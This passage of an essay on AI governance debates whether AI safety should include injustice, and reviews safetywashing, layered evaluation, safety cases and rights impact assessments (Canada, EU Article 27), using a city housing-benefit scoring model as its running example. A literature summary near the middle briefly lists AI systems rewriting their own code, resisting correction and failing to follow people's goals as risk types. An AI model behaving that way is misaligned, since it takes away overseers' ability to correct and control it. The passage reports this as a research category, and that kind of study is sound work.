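4. So AI safety should cover all research aimed at preventing harm from AI, including harm from bias, invasions of privacy and lost jobs.

They compare this with two rival definitions of AI safety. One limits the field to catastrophes from future systems, but most technical safety research uses existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. The other definition treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. That would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would tend to seek power, which many researchers consider central.

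Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on both sides to publish in the same places, and AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Some researchers were already trying to bring the two groups together. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 meeting between safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict between such groups but finds that they want many of the same outcomes.

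The third premise is the doubtful one. An ideal community free to choose any project will, almost by definition, do at least as well as one that has ruled some out, but real funders have limited time and misjudge projects. Suppose a panel can pay for only one of two projects. The first would cut the chance of a disaster that kills a million people from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000, saving 100 lives on average. The second would certainly spare 500 households a wrongful suspension. The panel can count the households afterwards, but it will never know whether the estimated reduction in risk was right or ten times too high. A panel that has to show results will tend to choose the second project, even if the first would do more good.

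Some people fear that a wide definition will draw attention away from catastrophic risk in this way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority. It would still get priority if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect that it does not. Their reply is right in principle but does not help the panel, which cannot easily judge how much harm the research would prevent. A funder could reserve part of its budget for research on unlikely disasters, as some already do for other hard-to-measure research. This would protect the work but would also bring back a boundary between it and other safety research within the wider field.

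Lazar and Nelson observed in 2023 that large AI companies were advertising their investment in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

Counting injustice as a safety failure may also have political drawbacks. *Alignment and safety part one*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complains that the Trump administration and technology interests have dismissed fears about unemployment, killer robots and extinction by associating AI safety with "wokeness", and says that early safety work on racial and gender bias made this easier. This may be true, but opponents who want to dismiss a field can usually find something to associate it with, and the complaint gives no reason to think that biased systems do less harm.

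Even the widest of these definitions, which is based on harm, does not cover every injustice. Whether the wrong flags in group B count depends on whether suspicion is itself a harm, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that safety research usually takes for granted what is harmful. They also leave out work that seeks justice for people after the event, which would exclude much of the Dutch compensation scheme. Domination can also exist without causing harm in the ordinary sense.

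### What safety researchers already study

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that published safety research already addresses a wide range of risks in existing systems, so the field should describe itself in a way that includes them all. They object to the common idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They think this idea puts off researchers who have other reasons to care about safety, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt the danger of extinction resist safety measures in general.

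On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers on AI that also used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". This produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. After reading them, they kept 383 and sorted these into eight types of risk, listed here from the most to the least common:

- noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual inputs;
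- lack of monitoring, including models whose workings nobody can inspect;
- misspecification, where designers misunderstand what a system should do;
- lack of control enforcement, where a system does not follow people's goals;
- unsafe exploration, where a system does damage while learning;
- deliberate attacks that try to fool a model;
- conditions that change after training;
- undesirable behaviour, such as a machine rewriting its own code or resisting correction.

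The few papers that directly discuss extinction are in the last and smallest group. This is good evidence against equating published safety research with existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh stress that they do not want to diminish research on extinction, and acknowledge leaving out the online forums where much of that discussion happens. Their search also ended three years ago.

The review is much weaker evidence that injustice is a safety failure. None of its eight types of risk is discrimination or unequal power, though some include threats to privacy and human agency. The researchers did not search for words such as "fair" or "bias", and they excluded papers that applied only to one field, which could have removed studies of welfare systems. The most common type is a problem of reliability. Someone defending the narrow view of safety could therefore cite the same 383 papers as support.

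### Safetywashing

Companies may also use a wide definition of safety to present ordinary improvements as safety progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how easily this could happen. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one general capability score, which explained about 71% of the variation between the models. They then compared the models' rankings on that score with their rankings on various safety tests. If the rankings nearly match, a company can improve its safety results just by building a more capable model. The researchers treated a correlation below 40% as low.

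| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Not filling gaps in the facts with stereotypes | −37.3% |

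The three tests at the bottom measure bias, and they are the hardest to use for safetywashing. On BBQ Ambiguous, more capable models tended to do worse. But a variant in which the question supplies the missing facts had a 76.8% correlation with capability, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting it as a safety result. A low correlation does not prove that a test is good, and the models studied are far weaker than today's, so the figures may have changed. Still, these results give no reason to single out work on bias as the part of the field that lets companies safetywash.

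Ren and colleagues would define AI safety research as work towards goals that are measurably separate from general capability. This definition makes sense for deciding what to fund, because companies will improve capability anyway, but less sense for judging whether a service is safe. If a more capable translation system stops turning "antibiotics" into "insecticides", patients are safer, whether or not anyone set out to do safety research.

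Fearnley and Habli use the safetywashing study to support a more general concern that a wide concept can hide conflicts between goals. Suppose a city gives each system a safety score out of 100 by averaging one mark for wrongful suspensions with another for equal treatment. A new model raises the first mark from 60 to 90 and lowers the second from 70 to 50. The average rises from 65 to 70, so the city announces that the system is safer, and group B never learns that its position has got worse. But averaging causes this problem, and the city could instead publish both marks under the heading of safety. Narrow definitions can also hide problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that if safety means only future catastrophes, developers can talk about those while resisting effective regulation of what they sell now.

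### When more data cannot settle the question

The arguments so far assume that someone can say what counts as harm and how much of it is acceptable. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, question this assumption:

1. Nobody can judge whether a system is safe without deciding what "safe" means for that system.
2. The people affected disagree about this, partly because their values have no common unit of measurement, so neither more data nor better mathematics can settle it.
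3. In a democracy, the people affected should take part in settling such disagreements.
4. So making a system safe requires deliberation with the people it affects.

Dobbe and colleagues explain the second premise with an old puzzle about when a heap of sand, losing one grain at a time, stops being a heap. Some philosophers think there is an exact number of grains, but we do not know it. Others think no such number exists, and a third group thinks the answer depends on how a community uses the word "heap". Dobbe and colleagues find the same three attitudes among people who work on AI.

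A city could similarly ask when checking on a family becomes harassment. If it believes there is a right answer, it will study tenants' behaviour to find out how many letters a year they will put up with. If tenants believe no number could capture what is wrong with being watched, they may refuse the scoring system altogether. If the answer depends on convention, the council and the tenants' association could agree on a limit of two letters a year and measure whether the city keeps to that limit.

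Each approach has a weakness. Studying behaviour misses people who leave few traces, and can itself become surveillance. Refusal leaves open what the city should do instead. An agreed limit can make people forget that they disagreed. Dobbe and colleagues would therefore use all three and add *dissent*, which includes objections to a system's purpose or rules, not just to one of its results. For example, a tenant who objects to the 14-day deadline might change it for everybody, while appealing against a suspension corrects only one decision.

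The argument gives good reasons for involving tenants, but Dobbe and colleagues go too far in concluding that "deliberation should be the goal of AI Safety". A well-run public meeting could vote to keep a policy of stopping payments before anyone checks the facts, leaving families in as much danger as before. A small group can take part in every discussion and still lose every vote. The argument also does not show that injustice is a safety failure, because it concerns who should decide, and the people affected might prefer to call discrimination illegal rather than unsafe.

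### Rights as risks

They could have a good reason for that choice. Safety engineers accept some risk and weigh it against cost. Suppose a city could save €200,000 a year by running extra checks only on families of one ethnic origin. A risk assessor might rate the families' distress as minor and call the risk tolerable given the savings. Discrimination law would generally forbid the policy however much it saved. Rights campaigners may therefore worry that if injustice is treated as a safety problem, officials will treat rights as something they can trade off.

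They may also worry about who makes these trade-offs. Engineers and consultants usually carry out safety assessments, and they can reduce a family with a claim against the city to an entry in a spreadsheet. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, notes that even when Kamala Harris, then US vice president, spoke of threats to "our most vulnerable populations", she still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* similarly notes that the expertise to reduce harm effectively and legitimately often lies outside the companies that develop AI models.

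System safety can avoid part of this problem, since Leveson's method enforces constraints instead of estimating probabilities. A railway forbids running trains with open doors regardless of the savings, and a city could require equal treatment in the same way. But a manager who writes a constraint into a safety plan can usually delete it. A legal right binds the manager too, and lets the family go to court. Safety engineers can help an office respect a right, for example by finding the step at which staff violate it, but they should not decide whether the office has to respect it.

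### What official definitions changed

Governments have differed on whether AI safety includes preventing injustice. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents. In Wang's reading, the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as one of the things that make a system unsafe, and it also made protection from algorithmic discrimination a separate principle. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, focused on models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A benefits model that discriminated could therefore comply with the bill despite falling short of the Blueprint's standards, while a model that met those standards in normal use might still help someone build a weapon.

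Wang calls safety a *boundary object*, an idea loose enough that groups with different aims can use it to cooperate without agreeing on what it means. This looseness helps explain why governments found the idea useful at international meetings and why its content changed so easily.

| Official use | What it included | What it dropped or moved |
|---|---|---|
| UK summit at Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse, loss of control, and "societal harms" such as bias and disruption to jobs | Little; critics thought it included too much |
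| UK AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023 | Effects on democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination, among other things | Nothing from the summit's three headings |
| The same body as the AI Security Institute, from February 2025 | Serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime | Bias, which the government said would not be a focus |
| India AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | Access, trust, and testing in more languages and settings | Existential risk, which no longer led the agenda |

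British public bodies had the same legal duties not to discriminate before and after the institute changed its name. But a council that wanted to know whether a language model treated ethnic groups differently could no longer expect a specialised government body to prioritise that question. The International AI Safety Report also dropped bias in 2026. Both cases suggest that including discrimination in the definition of "safety" gives people only fragile protection from it. A minister can change an institute's priorities with an announcement, but Parliament would have to vote to change the Equality Act.

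The change of title from "safety" to "impact" led some Western journalists to report that India's summit had sidelined safety. Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired its working group on safe and trusted AI, rejects this in a podcast, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). He says that more than 60% of the events dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters, but that figure covers too many subjects to show how much attention safety received. His better evidence is the group's guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed, and its planned Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tests and methods for places with few resources. The Commons has too little money to develop tests of its own.

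Ravindran also defends the new framing. In countries where AI could bring basic health care to people who lack it, he thinks it would be wrong to open the conversation with a 0.0001% chance of extinction. This is an argument about equity, since people without a doctor lose more from delay than people who have one. But his figure was rhetorical, not an estimate. If the true risk is much higher, people in poor countries have as much to lose as anyone. The summit shows that a wider framing can keep safety on the agenda while changing which risks come first.

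### The positions still standing

The first option is to define safety broadly, as preventing all serious harm from AI. Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* applies the engineering definition of safety to the use of AI, and mentions social harm alongside physical and psychological harm. A broad definition suits a public office because the same people and procedures often cause several kinds of harm, which one investigation can find together. Without a way to rank harms, however, it will overload whoever applies it. It also does not cover unchecked power that does no harm.

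Another option is to keep several named concepts and examine them side by side. A city could report separately on wrongful suspensions, differences between groups, appeals and its control over the supplier. People who favour this option disagree about how the concepts are related. Fearnley and colleagues suggest that an AI system has to be safe to be ethical. *Safe AI and moral AI*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, treats safety and morality as independent concepts, so a system could have either without the other. The city can publish its four reports without settling this disagreement. A greater difficulty is that naming the concepts separately does not guarantee them separate budgets, and officials under pressure may read only the report called "safety".

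The remaining option is to define safety narrowly and rely on strong rights law alongside it. The EU AI Act leans this way by treating safety and fundamental rights as separate matters. This avoids turning rights into risks and gives engineers a task they can finish. But even a narrow field cannot ignore society. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) warns AI researchers that no technical field is certain to help humanity regardless of how people apply its results. Rights law also protects people only as far as they can use it. The Dutch parents had a right of appeal for years before the highest court changed its mind.

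The three positions differ on how to classify wrong flags that an official clears within a week. Under the wide concept, these flags are a mild safety failure if suspicion counts as harm. With several concepts, they are a failure of equity in a system that may be safe. On the narrow view, they are a matter for discrimination law. A conscientious city would try to reduce them whichever position it took. In a less conscientious city, the position determines whether a safety officer has to look for the difference between the groups or whether it stays hidden until somebody in group B finds out and sues.

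## How these dimensions can be assessed and enforced

A safety officer who must look for wrongful suspensions or differences between groups needs a way to find them and someone who will act on the findings. Methods range from laboratory tests to public hearings. They differ in what they detect, and even more in what happens after a bad result.

### Testing in three layers

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers, each covering more of the system's setting than the last. The researchers designed the framework for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, but they think it may suit other systems too.

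The *capability* layer covers the model and its parts. Before the scoring model affects anyone, the city could run it on old claims and count the wrong flags in each group. This test might show that the model performs poorly on claims with irregular earnings, but it would not show whether people understand the letter.

At the *human interaction* layer, evaluators study people who use the system or are affected by its results. Suppose the city picks 200 of the 400 flagged households at random and sends them a plainer letter that states what the city suspects. If 20 households miss the deadline with the old letter and 10 with the new one, the new letter may have halved missed deadlines, but chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one month in 14. If the same rates hold for three months, the probability of chance producing the combined gap falls to about one in 1,000.

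The *systemic impact* layer covers wider effects, such as eligible families who stop applying because they fear an investigation. These effects are hard to attribute to the model. If applications fall by 5% in the year after the launch, the cause may be the model or a rise in wages. The city would learn more by introducing the model in half of its districts first, although rumours about investigations could spread to the other districts and affect applications there too.

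Weidinger and colleagues also collected the evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most tested capability, and few covered the other two layers. Of the 83 on stereotyping and other misrepresentation of groups, 60 covered only text. Researchers have had three years to fill these gaps, but the likely reason for them remains. A laboratory can repeat a capability test on each new model overnight, whereas a study of tenants takes months and may apply to only one office.

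The framework helps an office decide what to assess, but not which results are good enough. Weidinger and colleagues accept this and point out that evaluators always judge results against a standard people have chosen.

### A safety case for the housing service

A safety case sets out its claims and evidence so that an outsider can find any weak steps in the argument. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988.

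*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to ethics. The argument's main claim is that using the system in its intended setting is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Separate arguments cover benefits, harms and limits on people's autonomy, and each produces a table showing how much falls on each group. An argument about justice then uses the tables together to assess whether the distribution is fair.

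Porter and colleagues would not deploy a system if it puts a group at risk with no benefit, or with very little benefit and no compensation, and the designers cannot fix this. The city's households with correct claims would need compensation under this rule, because they gain almost nothing from being flagged and may lose their rent money. Households could benefit from the checks if investigators also looked for underpayments.

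A short safety case for the city might start from the assertion that using this model to choose which claims to check, under the present procedures, is acceptably safe for the households concerned. That assertion depends on at least four others.

| | Claim | Evidence needed | Position today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The model finds many more errors than random checks, including underpayments | Results of 40 random checks a month; number of underpayments corrected | Unproven, because the city makes no random checks |
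| Control | No payment stops until an official has reached the household and established a reason | A log of every suspension, with its date and reason | False, because late papers are enough to stop a payment |
| Challenge | A household can learn what the city suspects and correct a mistake before the next rent is due | Interviews with flagged households, including those that never replied; time taken to correct mistakes | False, because the letter gives no reason and nobody can appeal against a flag |
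| Context | The letter and the model work for people with irregular earnings or little of the official language | Wrong flags by group; letters tested on readers of each main language | False for the letter, untested for the model |

The case also needs a stopping condition. The city could commit not to launch the model, or to switch it off, if an eligible household loses a rent payment before an official has checked the facts. One clerical slip should probably not end the service, so the first such loss might halt suspensions until staff find the cause, and a second loss with the same cause might halt the model. The present rules lead the city to suspend 16 correct claims a month, so under them the city would have to switch the model off within a month.

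A careless safety case can be worse than none. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because its writers assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. City managers could easily make the same assumption about a model that has met its target every month. Somebody who does not want the model should read the case and have the power to reject it.

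Porter and colleagues also acknowledge that many items in their tables, such as psychological harm and lost autonomy, have no agreed measure. They illustrate their method with an imaginary robo-taxi service and leave real examples to later work.

### Which questions numbers can settle

The control claim is easy to check by looking in the log for any suspension without a good reason, though someone still has to make sure that staff fill in the log honestly. Once the city has decided how many readers should understand a letter, it can also measure how many do.

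But suppose the 100 lowest-scoring of the 400 flagged claims contain 45 errors, and correcting each one saves €800. If the city checked only the other 300, it would give up €36,000 a month and spare 55 households with correct claims an investigation, at a cost of about €650 per household. An analyst can calculate this cost but can't determine whether it is worth paying. The council should decide that in public, because it answers to both the taxpayers who would lose the money and the tenants who would avoid an investigation.

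One way to keep such judgements visible is to rate each right separately. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a European Commission method for EU-funded researchers in which assessors rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right. They use no numeric scores and do not average across rights, so an improvement in privacy cannot hide a rise in discrimination. The drawback is that two assessors can choose the same level when one has in mind a risk of one in 50 and the other a risk of one in five. An office that has a numeric estimate should publish it alongside the level.

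### Canada's questionnaire

An *impact assessment* is a structured forecast of what a system will do to people. The Government of Canada has one of the longest-running schemes. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The answers put a system on one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties.

A department answers the questions about its own proposed system. If its precautions earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. A system that scores 58% of the maximum risk would be on the third level, where a human must make the final decision. The deduction lowers its score to 49%, which puts it on the second level, where software may decide alone. A department can therefore use good answers about its precautions to avoid the requirement for a human decision, which is one of the most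 important precautions.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish the results of the federal questionnaire before a system goes into production, and to update them when the system's functions or scope change. According to AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, it also requires bias testing, peer review and ways to seek redress. The version published by the Government of Canada (2021) did not apply to national security systems or to anything developed or bought before April 2020. The directive binds only federal institutions, and Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) reports that Canada still has no general AI law. A Canadian city that bought the housing model would therefore not have to complete the questionnaire.

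### The European duty

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 27*, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty also covers anyone who uses AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover AI used to run critical infrastructure. The assessment has to describe:

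- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups the system is likely to affect;
- which specific harms those groups might suffer;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

These topics overlap with the city's safety case, but under Article 27 the city only has to describe them, without the proof a safety case requires. The city could truthfully write that its 14-day rule may leave families unable to pay their rent, give an address for complaints and still deploy the system. The article sets no level of harm at which deployers must stop and does not require them to consult the people affected. Deployers send the results to the national authority that supervises the Act, but do not need its approval. Article 27 is also not among the duties that carry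 the Act's main fines, so any penalty depends on national law.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the duties for high-risk uses such as deciding on benefits now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028. If a public body is already using a system when the duties begin, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless somebody significantly changes the system's design before then.

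The city could therefore launch its model in November 2027 and put off the assessment for another 32 months. At 16 a month, that would mean 512 suspensions of correct claims. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by nine civil society groups, warns that the delay rewards organisations that bring in systems early.

The amendment kept the assessment despite industry pressure to remove it, but lets deployers refer to parts of a data protection assessment they have already done. This avoids duplicate work where the two overlap. EDRi fears that some deployers will treat the data protection assessment as a substitute. In the city, such an assessment would probably cover whether staff store bank statements securely, but might leave out the 14-day deadline, which can hurt a family however well the city protects its data.

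The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a questionnaire for deployers, which is to become the standard form. The amendment also lets equality bodies and other rights authorities obtain documents through the national authority that supervises the Act, so an assessment may reach a body with a reason to scrutinise it.

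### Whether published assessments change anything

A duty to publish achieves little if few organisations comply. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. When researchers checked 391 employers after enforcement began in 2023, they found audits from only 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tool is covered, and the public cannot check their decision. The law concerns hiring, not public services, but a city that may decide for itself whether its system is "high-risk" could avoid its duties in a similar way.

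Canada's federal departments have done better in this respect. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that several have used the process, including the employment and transport agencies and the national police. The Open Government Portal holds assessments of tools for processing refugee sponsorships and of a border agency app that uses facial recognition. The quality of the assessments is harder to judge. The *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document, listed peer review, explanations and the timing of publication among the scheme's challenges. The Government of Canada (2025) has since published a guide intended to make peer reviews more consistent.

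Outsiders use the published assessments. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration and refugee lawyer who reads them to understand systems that affect his clients, including those used in decisions about who may work and who must live apart from a spouse. Publication helps him even if the department changes nothing. His example is much weaker evidence that the assessments lead departments to redesign or cancel systems.

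Amsterdam cancelled Smart Check because of the results of a live pilot. The city also controlled the model, and the official in charge was willing to accept a bad result.

Under a current US rule, federal agencies must by default stop using "high-impact" AI systems that lack minimum safeguards. Article 27 contains no such requirement. The Office of Management and Budget, which directs much of how federal agencies work, issued the rule in April 2025 and gave them a year to adopt the safeguards. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. But each agency decides which of its systems count as high-impact, and its own chief AI officer can waive the safeguards. The rule also does not bind cities, so an American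 city with the housing model could ignore it.

### Conditions in the contract

A city has most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. The present contract rewards the company for correct flags but does not penalise it when a wrong flag harms a household. The city could instead deduct €50 from the fee for each correct claim wrongly flagged beyond the first 100 each month. At the present rate of 160, the company would lose €3,000 a month, which gives it a reason to improve the model. But it might instead flag fewer claims, so the city would also have to track how many errors the model missed.

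The contract could also make the first payment depend on a test using the city's own claims, and let the city publish the results. A large supplier may refuse such terms from a small city, but will find it harder to refuse 20 cities that buy together. The terms still protect tenants only if the city checks and enforces them, because tenants are not parties to the contract and usually cannot enforce it themselves.

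### Social audits and citizen panels

In a *social audit*, people who use a service compare the official record with what happened to them, often at a public hearing where officials must respond. India requires such audits for its rural employment scheme. Villagers may discover that the register lists wages for work nobody did. The economists Farzana Afridi and Vegard Iversen found that audits in the state of Andhra Pradesh from 2006 to 2010 exposed many irregularities but did little to deter them, perhaps because officials were seldom penalized.

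Auditors in the city could visit 50 households whose housing support was suspended and compare the files with what the tenants say. A file might record only that papers never arrived, while the tenant explains that she could not read the letter. No test of the model would reveal this. The auditors would have to speak to people privately, because many would not want their neighbours to know that they claim housing support.

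A *citizen panel* suits questions of value better than questions of fact. Residents hear evidence from several sides, discuss it and make recommendations. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute asked two citizens' juries whether an AI system's accuracy mattered more than its ability to explain a decision. The jurors tended to prefer accuracy in medical cases, such as diagnosing a stroke, but wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice.

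Choosing panel members purely by lot can leave out the people most affected. If 5% of residents receive housing support, a random panel of 30 has about a 21% chance of including none of them. The city should reserve places for claimants and pay them for their time. Mantelero's (2026) advice note for researchers, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, treats participation as part of the assessment method. Porter and colleagues want an independent person present because the loudest and wealthiest participants could otherwise dominate.

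A city can consult people without having to act on their advice. Amsterdam went ahead with its live pilot of Smart Check even though its Participation Council had asked it to abandon the plan. A panel would have more influence if the city had to respond to its recommendations in writing before launching a system, and more still if the panel could postpone the launch until the elected council had voted.

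### Tools without a single purpose

Most of these methods assume that an office knows what its system is for. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that this assumption fails for general-purpose models, which will attempt almost any task described in words. They focus on British policing but expect the same problem in other public services.

The argument starts with how people build a narrow tool, which does one job. To make the tool work at all, developers must define the task, collect examples of right answers and measure errors. This also gives a safety assessor most of what she needs. An office using a general-purpose model can skip all of these steps and write a prompt, so the safety work becomes optional.

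Relins and Birks go through four things that assessors usually examine:

- **Accuracy:** a written summary can contain only true statements and still mislead by leaving something out, so there is no single error rate.
- **Bias:** a model may call one group "aggressive" and another "distressed", a difference that comparing error rates will not reveal.
- **Explanation:** a model can write a convincing reason for its answer that has little to do with how it reached it.
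- **Accountability:** an official finds it harder to question a fluent analysis than a score.

They also doubt that human review can help much. To find what is missing from a summary, an officer has to read the whole file, which is the work the summary was meant to save. An office also cannot simply reserve scrutiny for "high-stakes" uses, because a summary of an incident may seem routine until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child is in danger.

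The same thing could happen in the housing office. Suppose the city assesses a language model for use in summarising tenancy agreements. A month later, an investigator asks the model whether a tenant's explanation sounds believable. The city hasn't bought a new system or changed the old one, so nobody starts a new assessment. Article 27 requires a deployer to update its assessment when it considers that the use has changed, but managers may not know about the change.

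Relins and Birks go too far when they insist that any tool built on a general-purpose model needs the treatment they prescribe for such models, however narrow its task. When a tool reads the monthly rent from a tenancy agreement, there is a right answer to check against. If the city tested the model on 1,000 agreements that resemble its usual ones and found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 0.3%. The city could restrict the tool to that task and repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model. Human review can also take less time than they allow. An official can check a quoted clause in a minute even if finding it would have taken 20, but this check won't reveal another clause that the model missed.

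They recommend that rules distinguish narrow from general-purpose AI, and that public bodies prefer a narrow tool where one will do. Police should pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have good ways to test them for specific police tasks. An independent body should develop that evidence and have the power to decide which uses may go ahead.

The preference for narrow tools makes sense, although Rotterdam's fraud model was narrow and still performed badly. The full pause is harder to defend. If summaries saved each of 1,000 officers two hours a week, a year's pause would lose about 100,000 hours, some of which officers would have spent helping victims. The pause seems justified where staff would rely on a summary to decide whether to investigate a danger to a child. For tasks whose answers staff can check, using a tested and locked tool would keep more of the benefit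 than a pause.

### The price of waiting

Assessment costs money and delays services that people may need, though free tools reduce some of the cost. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, sets out a five-phase process for public authorities. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes software from the Catalan data protection authority that rates four risk indicators for each right. Both tools help an office organise its evidence, but staff still have to interview tenants and test letters.

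Whom a delay harms depends on the service. Suppose an assessment delays the scoring model by four months. The city misses about 800 errors that the model would have found beyond those found by random checks, but 64 households with correct claims keep their payments. Now suppose the city has a tool like the one Hans de Zwart suggested for Amsterdam, which finds and writes to people who are entitled to support but have not applied. The tool's mistakes would do little harm, but if 300 households are each missing €250 a month, the same delay costs them €300,000 in total, which they may never get back.

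The city should therefore test the letter-sending tool for a week or two and then start using it. It should spend much longer testing the scoring model, because a mistake can cause a family to lose its home. The short test would no longer be enough for the letter-sending tool if investigators began using the list of missing applicants to look for fraud.

The city could run a limited pilot now, using the scoring model to select claims for checking but keeping every payment going until an official has established a reason to stop it. The city would still find most of the errors, and would learn how the model treats different groups before anyone lost money. Relins and Birks warn that offices find it hard to give up a tool once staff depend on it and managers have promised savings. To guard against this, the city could end the pilot after six months unless the council reviews the results by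 group and the tenants' accounts, then votes to continue.
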